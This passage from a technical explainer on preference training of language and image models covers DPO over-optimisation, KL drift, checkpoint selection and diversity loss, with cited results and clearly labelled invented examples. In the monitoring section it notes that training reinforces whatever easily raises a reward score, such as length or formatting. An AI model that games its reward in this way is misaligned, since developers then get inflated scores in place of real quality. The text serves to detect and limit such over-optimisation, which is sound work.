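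Their smallest example resembles the three-answer one given for IPO, but with conflicting labels. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is the same whether A and B each have a probability of 0.5 or C, an answer that nobody compared, has a probability of 1.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to generate sequences of three tokens, each drawn from three options, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations and then trained it on a single preference pair. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC (here the hinge loss of SLiC-HF applied to DPO's learned margin) moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the pair. With DPO, these sequences differed between runs. Using a single pair deliberately exaggerates the problem, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible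 texts.

### How the win rate rises and falls

The main experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. Every run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, in random order to avoid position bias.

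The win rates rose as the model's KL divergence from the reference model began to grow, then fell as it grew further. With small values of β, which allow the most drift, models did best after about 25% of the pass, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. Gemma 2 2B showed similar trends on a dialogue dataset.

The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found earlier for separate reward models:

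R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL

R is zero at d = 0, so it is most naturally read as the gain over the starting model. The constants a and b have to be fitted to each set of runs. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(a/b − 1), and the formula then simplifies to

R(d) / R(d*) = x·(1 − log x), with x = d/d*

The following values come from this equation:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
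|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 85% |
| 0.5 times | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 times | 92% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at four times the ideal loses 39%. A developer who is unsure should therefore stop early. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the table suggests. The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and under that quadratic the whole gain would be lost at four times the ideal KL divergence.

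IPO, whose loss has a finite target, was more resistant to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or none. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, but DPO with a larger β also stays closer to the reference model. IPO also scored well below DPO in Fan and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, so its resistance to over-optimisation doesn't make it the better method.

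Model size mattered too. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost at once. Larger models can also over-optimise. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. The models' win rates against their starting versions rose during the first few passes and then dropped sharply. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation runs on Llama 3 8B, the decline began after a single pass. The timing of the peak varies so much that the number of steps used in one run isn't a safe guide for another.

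### Why the training log misses the peak

Rafailov and colleagues compared reward accuracy with win rate across their checkpoints and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

Loss on held-out pairs isn't a safe stopping signal either. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best model available. Like reward accuracy, this loss measures only how well the model ranks existing answers.

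The implicit reward of the preferred outputs is more informative because it can serve as a rough measure of drift. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred outputs, they resemble samples from it, so the average of log p₀(A) − log p(A) approximates KL(reference model ‖ trained model). This reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. At β = 0.1, an average preferred reward of −1.6 corresponds to about 16 nats. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity and found the same hump. In their runs, win rates improved with some fall in the likelihood of preferred outputs, then declined as it fell further. The approximation fails when the preferred outputs come from a different model, as they do in many public datasets.

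A run can over-optimise even if answer length stays stable. On the 2.8B model, DPO with a length penalty still over-optimised, perhaps more than ordinary DPO.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that DPO's penalty on drift works only near the starting point. Write h for the learned margin before multiplication by β. For small h, the DPO loss is approximately

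0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term pushes the two outputs apart, and the last term limits this separation. If the outputs were sampled from the current model, the average gradient of h² would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term would act as the intended penalty. But the outputs in a fixed dataset stay the same as the model changes, so the penalty no longer covers what the model produces.

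Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = [p(A)/p₀(A)] × [p(B)/p₀(B)]

A pair's weight, w, falls as the model becomes less likely to produce its outputs. In the sky pair, A gained 5 nats and B lost 10, so w = e^(−5), or about 0.007. In the version where A lost 5 nats and B lost 20, w = e^(−25), and the pair has practically no influence. IS-DPO therefore stops training on pairs whose outputs the model has become much less likely to produce, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

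Very large weights would make training unstable, so the method caps them. The printed formula takes the larger of the weight w and the limit, which would set a minimum, whereas a cap requires the smaller of the two. In the reported tests, a limit with a logarithm of 1 worked best.

One experiment compared IS-DPO with other methods for training Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model in place of humans to label preferences and judge the results. At β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats (√KL of about 5.5) without declining. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still had the highest win rate.

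The gains were smaller in a single pass at β = 0.05. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8%, and χPO, a method that penalises drift more strongly, 6.9%. The correction is therefore most useful when β is too small for the length of the run, and raising β or stopping earlier is simpler to try first.

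Barla and colleagues use several models instead of a weight. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. At generation time, it gives each output the lowest probability any of the models assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An output therefore gains little if one model overrates it by chance. With three models for Llama and two for each of the 7B models, win rates rose and then stayed level. Splitting the data further made the 7B models worse, since each part had fewer pairs.

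At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO's Llama model won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model. χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with an added likelihood term won 69.7%. But PEPO has to run all of its models to generate each answer, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that the developer can train further.

### How much drift the data can support

A KL budget is the KL divergence a developer is willing to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how it should depend on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that for normally distributed rewards

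gain ≤ s·√( 2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

Here K is the KL budget, s is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant. At most, the data can help a model choose the best of these, and the best of n normally distributed rewards is on average at most s·√(2·log n) above the mean. Making K much larger than log(pM) therefore adds risk without raising the possible gain.

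The useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1 for simplicity, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the budget from 9.9 to 12.2 nats and the bound on the gain by only 11%. A developer whose dataset is ten times larger than the pilot should not expect the model to tolerate ten times as much drift.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward achievable this way grew in proportion to √(log M), up to a constant, where M is the number of training comparisons (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

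These results don't give a threshold for stopping a DPO run. Picking the best of 8,192 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 8 nats by the standard formula, whereas IS-DPO levelled off at about 30 nats without getting worse. Training can change a model's wording in many ways that increase KL divergence without affecting quality. The experiments also tested selection with an explicit reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

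The safe distance also depends on the model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used reinforcement learning without a reference model to train Pythia models on the same summarisation task. The 1B and 6.9B models stayed stable at KL divergences where the 2.8B model was severely over-optimised. They ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, a KL limit measured on one model is at best a rough guess for another.

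### Manifold drift in image generators

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) study image generators that learn a velocity. They describe the images that the pretrained model can produce as a surface, or manifold, in the much larger space of all possible pixel combinations. The exact optimum of DPO's objective changes only how often the model produces each image on that surface. FlowDPO, the velocity version of Diffusion-DPO, changes the paths from noise to image, and its loss doesn't keep the paths' endpoints on the surface.

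Han and colleagues prove that if a training step pushes an endpoint on a smooth surface even partly perpendicular to that surface, the endpoint leaves the surface, provided the step is small enough. The proof doesn't show that every FlowDPO run drifts, so they tested the idea on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two hills as the preferred region and a dip as the rejected one. They trained each method for 10,000 steps and generated 10,000 samples from each.

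| Training | β | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 1 | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| FlowDPO | 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO | 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO | 500 | 41.8% | 88.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning on preferred samples | – | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO | 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

Scoring samples only by region would rank FlowDPO at β = 1 above the other FlowDPO runs, although none of that run's samples were valid. ThermoDPO, the researchers' own method, is used here in its reweighted form. It adds a loss term that grows with the model's error on the preferred sample, so widening the margin alone can't make the loss small.

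They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for how accurately the images rendered text. They scored the results on text accuracy and on three measures not used in training. UniReward, like HPS v3, is a learned image scorer.

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPS v3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
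| FlowDPO with a penalty on drift | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |

FlowDPO improved the trained score while all three held-out scores fell, a clear case of over-optimisation. Plain fine-tuning had the best held-out scores, and ThermoDPO scored slightly lower on them but produced much better text. A simple penalty on the distance from the reference model's velocity prevented most of the decline in held-out scores.

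The damage also depended on guidance, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. The table uses a guidance of 4.5. At 2.0, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93, HPS v3 from 5.38 to 7.18 and UniReward from 2.78 to 2.97, and only GenEval fell. A comparison between checkpoints should therefore use the sampling settings that users will have.

In a human evaluation on 30 prompts, ThermoDPO generally beat the other methods on visual quality and was competitive on text accuracy. With so few prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the evaluation can detect only large differences.

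### What is known about γ

The studies above vary β, training time, model size, the amount of data or the method. They show that a model can drift too far, but not that a larger target margin makes this worse. As explained earlier, a larger γ acts partly like a longer run. Comparing runs after the same number of steps could therefore make a large γ look harmful just because the model has probably drifted further.

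Existing experiments on the margin γ don't separate its own effect from that of drift, the distance a model moves from its starting point during training. In Meng and colleagues' sweep, the win rate rose and then fell as γ grew, but the finished models had probably drifted by different amounts. Çağatan and Akgün report that large margins combined with high learning rates worsen over-optimisation in SimPO, but both settings also tend to increase drift.

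PEPO tests the opposite approach, since its loss, −log σ(m + λ), amounts to a negative target margin. In theory, λ should be large when a pair has few labels. If three of four annotators prefer A, λ lowers the best-fitting margin from 1.10 to 0, but if 30 of 40 do, the margin falls only to 0.92. In practice, though, Barla and colleagues treated λ as an ordinary hyperparameter and found that it made little difference within the range they tried.

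No published experiment appears to compare several values of γ at the same KL divergence. A developer could run one by training with γ = 0 and two or three larger values, saving checkpoints throughout, and plotting win rate against √KL for each run. If the curves coincide, γ only changes how soon the run reaches its peak, and adjusting the number of steps would have the same effect. If a larger γ gives a lower peak, the margin itself is harmful, and if it gives a higher one, the margin is worth keeping.

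### A monitoring procedure

A good default is to set aside about 1,000 prompts for choosing a checkpoint and another 1,000 for checking the choice. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 points, so two checkpoints 3 points apart are hard to distinguish. Using 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

**Training logs should include drift as well as margins.** They should record the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected outputs separately, as the previous section recommends. At each checkpoint, they should also include an estimate of the KL divergence, found by generating new answers, computing log p(y) − log p₀(y) for each whole answer y, and averaging the results. Average length and a measure of diversity, which the next section covers, belong in the logs too. Image generators don't provide these probabilities directly, but the average squared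 difference between the trained and reference models' predictions on the same noisy images is a usable measure of drift.

**As advised earlier, the judge should be one that did not label the pairs.** According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), training reinforces whatever easily raises a reward score, such as length, formatting or high contrast in images.

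Two judges can also disagree sharply. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO with a length penalty had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO according to a reward model (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one according to GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%). When this happens, a person should read a sample of the disputed answers before the run continues. Image evaluations should use at least two scorers that played no part in building the preference pairs.

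A reasonable schedule is to evaluate the model before training, after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the first pass, and at least twice in each later pass. Some of the runs above peaked after a quarter of a pass, so a single evaluation at the end would have missed their best checkpoint. If β is small or the learning rate is high, it helps to add more evaluations in the first quarter.

**The rule for stopping and choosing a checkpoint should be fixed in advance.** Any checkpoint that fails a required test, such as a minimum refusal rate or mathematics score, is ineligible. Training should stop when the win rate has been at least 3 points (about two standard errors) below its best value at two consecutive evaluations. The final model should be the earliest eligible checkpoint within 1.5 points (about one standard error) of the best.

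This example uses invented numbers. The win rate compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 1,000 prompts, so it begins at 50%. Every checkpoint passes the required tests.

| Checkpoint | Data used | Learned margin | Reward accuracy | Held-out loss | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | 61% | 0.65 | 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 65% | 0.61 | 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 68% | 0.58 | 16 | 64% |
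| 4 | 75% | 2.3 | 70% | 0.57 | 36 | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 3.0 | 71% | 0.59 | 64 | 56% |

Checkpoint 3 has the highest win rate. Checkpoint 4 is 4 points lower and checkpoint 5 is 8 points lower, so the developer stops after checkpoint 5. The rule selects checkpoint 2 because it is only 1 point below the best, and its KL divergence is a quarter of checkpoint 3's. Choosing by learned margin or reward accuracy would have selected checkpoint 5, and choosing by held-out loss would have selected checkpoint 4.

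The developer can use the fitted curve to check the rule's choice. Dividing R(d) = d·(a − b·log d) by d, where d = √KL, gives a straight line in log d, so the developer subtracts 50 from each win rate, divides by √KL and fits a line. The fit gives a ≈ 9.1 and b ≈ 4.1, which puts the peak at √KL ≈ 3.5, or about 12 nats. That lies between checkpoints 2 and 3 and agrees with the rule's choice. Five noisy points can't locate a peak precisely, so the measured win rates should take priority over the fit.

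The developer then evaluates checkpoint 2 on the reserved prompts, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the improvement disappears, the starting model is the safer choice. If the first checkpoint had scored best, the model would probably have been changing too fast during training, and a new run with a lower learning rate or a larger β would be more useful than extra evaluations of the old run.

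## Measuring and limiting the loss of diversity

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can still have a high win rate, because judges usually see one answer per prompt. Preference training often narrows a model's outputs in this way. A larger margin could plausibly narrow them further, but most of the evidence concerns preference training in general rather than margin size.

### Why larger reward differences narrow the outputs

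The exact optimum given earlier multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and β = 1. These factors are 2.72, 2.23 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row below. The last column is the effective number of answers, which is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p·log p. It is 3 when all three answers are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same one.

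| Rewards | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 2.8 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 20, 16, 0 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the rewards by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. Losing the third answer may be an improvement, but the second answer, which is almost as good as the first, nearly disappears too. Two answers with equal rewards would keep their original probability ratio at any reward scale, so the unwanted narrowing comes from magnifying small differences in reward.

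A target margin magnifies small differences the most, as the calculation on margin inflation showed. At β = 1, raising γ from 0 to 3 would make the first answer 4.7 times as likely as the second, up from 1.2 times.

Real training can depart from this optimum because probability can also move to outputs outside the pairs. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with DPO until the learned margin, before multiplication by β, reached 1,540 nats, whereas with IPO the margin stayed near its target of 5. A margin of 1,540 means that the rejected output has become vanishingly unlikely relative to the preferred one. It doesn't measure how many other outputs remain, because the lost probability may spread over many new answers or gather on a few.

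In the idealised model of *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), DPO evens out the probabilities of the preferred solutions. But it does not favour solutions that differ in concept, and it shifts probability towards longer ones.

### Measuring diversity in text

Every measure starts with several answers to the same prompt, generated with the same sampling settings.

The simplest measures count distinct words or short word sequences and divide by the total. Long answers score lower because they repeat more words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by dividing instead by the number of distinct sequences expected from random draws. Another option is to compress all the answers together, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller share of its original size. These methods measure wording rather than meaning, so scores can rise while the answers become more alike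 in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that over one model's training, EAD on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Researchers measure that distance by using a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and averaging the cosine distance between all pairs of vectors. Paraphrases get similar embeddings, so this measure doesn't mistake rewording for diversity, but it can miss other kinds of variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a model trained with embedding distance as its diversity reward. The model had the highest semantic distance of all the versions tested, but its diversity of tone and style fell substantially.

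The Vendi score turns the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers. It divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by the number of answers, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. Sixteen identical answers get a score of 1, and sixteen completely dissimilar answers get 16. If every pair among the sixteen has a similarity of 0.88, the score is about 1.9. The score can't exceed the number of samples, so models should be compared using the same number of samples from each.

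Entropy can also be calculated from the model's own probabilities, by averaging −log p(y) over its answers. This needs no second model, but Çağatan and Akgün point out that a model can raise its entropy by writing longer answers.

All these measures can give incoherent output a high score, because sixteen unrelated wrong answers look more varied than sixteen correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues saw this when they stopped a reasoning model from reasoning before it answered mathematics problems. A classifier found more contradictions between the model's answers, which counts as greater logical diversity, but the variety came from wrong answers and accuracy fell.

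### Measuring diversity in images

For images, one can generate 8 or 16 pictures per prompt from different random seeds, extract features with an image encoder such as DINO or CLIP, and compute average distances or a Vendi score. The choice of features matters because some can miss a loss of diversity. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with reinforcement learning and found that the pictures became visibly alike while the variation in the generator's compressed image representation hardly changed. In their example, making the eyes in a portrait slightly larger changes that representation but leaves the content almost the same.

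The entropy of the denoising steps is even less useful. In the generators that Tan and colleagues studied, each step adds noise of a fixed strength to the model's prediction. Training changes the prediction but not the noise, so this entropy stays constant even if diversity collapses.

Distances between encoder features can also overstate diversity, because distorted or off-prompt images lie far apart too. It helps to remove these images before measuring and to use an encoder that was not used in training.

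### How much of the loss comes from preference training?

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity using EAD, embedding distance, logical contradiction and the Vendi score.

The Think and Instruct versions both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, while Instruct learned from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero versions went through only reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

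| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss of diversity and very little of Think's. This is partly because Think had less diversity left before DPO, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained (11%, against 37% for Instruct). The two DPO stages used different pairs, and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, diversity rose slightly after DPO.

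Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. Among these, 83% of the fall in variety remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks and less than 10% on the coding test HumanEval. These shares cover all of post-training, not just DPO.

The RL-Zero versions kept most of their diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think. On story prompts, Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, although their effective number of different stories had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. Diversity scores are therefore hard to interpret without quality scores.

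Lost diversity also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same.

### Preferring rarer good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers go into the pairs. The method samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The top group contains answers scoring within ρ of the highest score, and the bottom group contains those within ρ of the lowest, where ρ is a percentage of the range between the two scores. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the bottom group. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made up of rare words, or judged distinctive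 by another language model.

With the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 from the earlier example, ordinary best-against-worst selection always selects the first answer as the preferred one. At ρ = 30%, the first two answers both qualify, and DivPO selects the rarer one.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Diversity is the number of unique values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The last two rows show results from training on freshly generated pairs.

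| Training | Diversity | Quality (ArmoRM) | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100.0% |
| DivPO, rare words | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

The headline gain of 45.6% is thus in percentage points, and diversity was more than six times as high with DivPO as with DPO. All valid outputs counted as equally good in this task, so DivPO could favour rare ones without losing reward.

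Creative writing involved a trade-off. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, DivPO at ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. The gain shrank when the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from those words:

| Source of the five words | Unique words in the stories | Quality (ArmoRM) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
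| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 30%, the stories had 15% more unique words and a 2% lower quality score than with DPO. ArmoRM also selected the pairs for the word lists, so an independent judge might find a larger or smaller drop in quality.

The rule helped much less when Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, adapted two versions of DivPO to agents that navigate simple worlds or shop online. Compared with DPO, neither version changed the average success rate or the variety of successful routes by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

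### Adding entropy to the objective

Another remedy is to reward entropy directly. If the objective is reward − β·KL + λ·entropy, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to

p₀^(β/(β+λ)) × exp(reward/(β+λ))

The entropy term weakens the effect of reward differences, as a larger β would, and also flattens the reference model's preferences. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used values equivalent to β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. If the reference model favours one of two equally good answers by 9 to 1, ordinary DPO leaves that ratio unchanged at the optimum, while adding the entropy term with these values reduces it to about 7.4 to 1.

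EntroPO outperformed a multi-turn version of DPO at fixing software bugs, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the DPO version of EntroPO solved 49.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and 57.7% when a selection system picked the best of 16. The second figure also depends on the selection system, so the 8-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of entropy. Raising the sampling temperature did not give a comparable gain.

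Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, drop the KL penalty and maximise entropy subject to a minimum average reward. For preference pairs, their method, QEMPO, has the loss −log σ(β·[log p(A) − log p(B)]), where β is their 1/λ. This is SimPO's loss without length averaging or the target margin γ. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from entropy maximisation, but state that γ is a practical addition that does not follow from the derivation. SimPO's link to entropy is therefore not evidence that its margin preserves diversity.

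Pan and colleagues compared QEMPO with Soft Preference Learning and a baseline they call RLHF. Soft Preference Learning, a 2025 method, gives entropy its own weight within the KL penalty. The baseline follows a published DPO recipe. Each cell shows the average of three diversity scores, followed by the MT-Bench grade.

| Model | Before training | RLHF baseline | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO |
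|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

QEMPO had higher diversity and slightly higher quality than the baseline on all four models. Soft Preference Learning gave the greatest diversity on Qwen 2.5 7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B its diversity and quality scores both fell below those of the untrained model.

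Entropy rewards are riskier in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own new answers. Pan and colleagues found that entropy could rise too far while the reward dropped sharply, because the model could always reduce its loss by making wrong answers more random. Training became much more stable when they applied the entropy term only to correct answers. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, entropy rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the stable ones. A 1B model did about as well with no entropy reward. A KL penalty kept training stable at a learning rate at which runs with only the entropy reward failed.

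For image generators, Tan and colleagues apply the entropy reward to encoder features instead of denoising steps. They report a better balance of quality and diversity on two generators, again using reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs.

### What is known about margins and diversity

No published sweep of γ seems to measure diversity across answers. *ξ-DPO* reported repetitive text within answers when the target was too high, but this can occur even if the answers differ from one another. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues from SimPO's gradient that γ drives the model's outputs towards saturation, where one token takes nearly all the probability. That would reduce variety, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on measurements.

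Ko and colleagues ran the closest direct test, setting a finite target margin between two successful actions at the same point in a task. The target is (α − 1) times the reference model's log-probability difference between the actions. At α = 1 the target is zero, so training preserves the reference model's probability ratio, and at α = 0 training makes the two actions equally likely. If the reference model makes one action four times as likely as the other, α = 0.5 reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. They use the ordinary DPO loss for pairs of a successful and a failed action.

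The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks. Route diversity is the effective number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts, so failed attempts lower it.

| α | Success rate | Route diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 87% | 0.42 |

The target between good outputs clearly affected diversity in this experiment, and the intermediate value was best on both measures. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when γ pushes preferred and rejected outputs further apart. On average across three benchmarks, ordinary DPO raised the success rate from 66% to 68% but lowered route diversity from 0.31 to 0.26. The full method reached a success rate of 76% and a route diversity of 0.35.

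Pan and colleagues varied β in QEMPO on the smallest Qwen model. Average diversity fell from 43.6 at β = 0.01 to 41.8 at β = 0.001, as the three-answer calculation would predict. The MT-Bench grade was 6.3 at both values. A smaller β also allows more drift, so the result supports the general mechanism but does not test γ.

Evidence on how the reward gap affects diversity is also confounded. Raising DivPO's ρ both widens the choice of unusual answers and reduces the reward gap, so its results can't separate the two effects. Choosing answers at random from the same two groups could separate them. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum rating gap from one to five and found length-controlled win rates between 36.6% and 39.0%. Over that range, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, so any effect on diversity in such a sweep could come from the smaller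 dataset.

### A test at equal quality

1. **Train comparable runs.** The runs proposed earlier for comparing values of γ at the same KL divergence will do, provided they share the same pairs, β and learning rate. To compare reward gaps instead, use the same number of pairs in every run.
2. **Generate sets of answers.** Take several hundred held-out prompts, some open-ended and some with checkable answers. Sample 16 answers per prompt at four or five temperatures. For images, use the same seeds and guidance settings for every model.
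3. **Remove failures before measuring diversity.** Have an independent judge or an automatic check mark each answer as acceptable or not, and report the acceptable share. For each prompt, compare equal numbers of acceptable answers from each model. Leave out prompts on which any model has fewer than four, and report how many there were, since those prompts are probably the hardest.
4. **Use measures that fail in different ways.** EAD and a Vendi score are a reasonable pair for text. Someone should also read about 50 sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them.
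5. **Plot diversity against quality.** Join each run's results across temperatures and compare the curves at the same quality. Repeat the training with new seeds before trusting a small difference.

The following numbers are invented. The win rate is against the starting model.

| Target margin | Temperature | Win rate | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.7 | 60% | 2.4 |
| γ = 0 | 1.0 | 56% | 3.0 |
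| γ = 3 | 0.7 | 62% | 1.9 |
| γ = 3 | 1.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| γ = 3 | 1.3 | 56% | 2.7 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the larger margin seems to have reduced diversity by half an effective answer. But the two runs are equally diverse at a win rate of 60%, so raising the temperature recovers the loss. The larger margin is a real disadvantage only for a developer who wants more variety and would accept a win rate of 56%, where it gives 2.7 effective answers instead of 3.0.

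If the larger margin gives less diversity at every acceptable level of quality, a smaller γ and a larger β are the first things to try. DivPO's selection rule is worth trying next when many different answers are equally good, as in the persona task.
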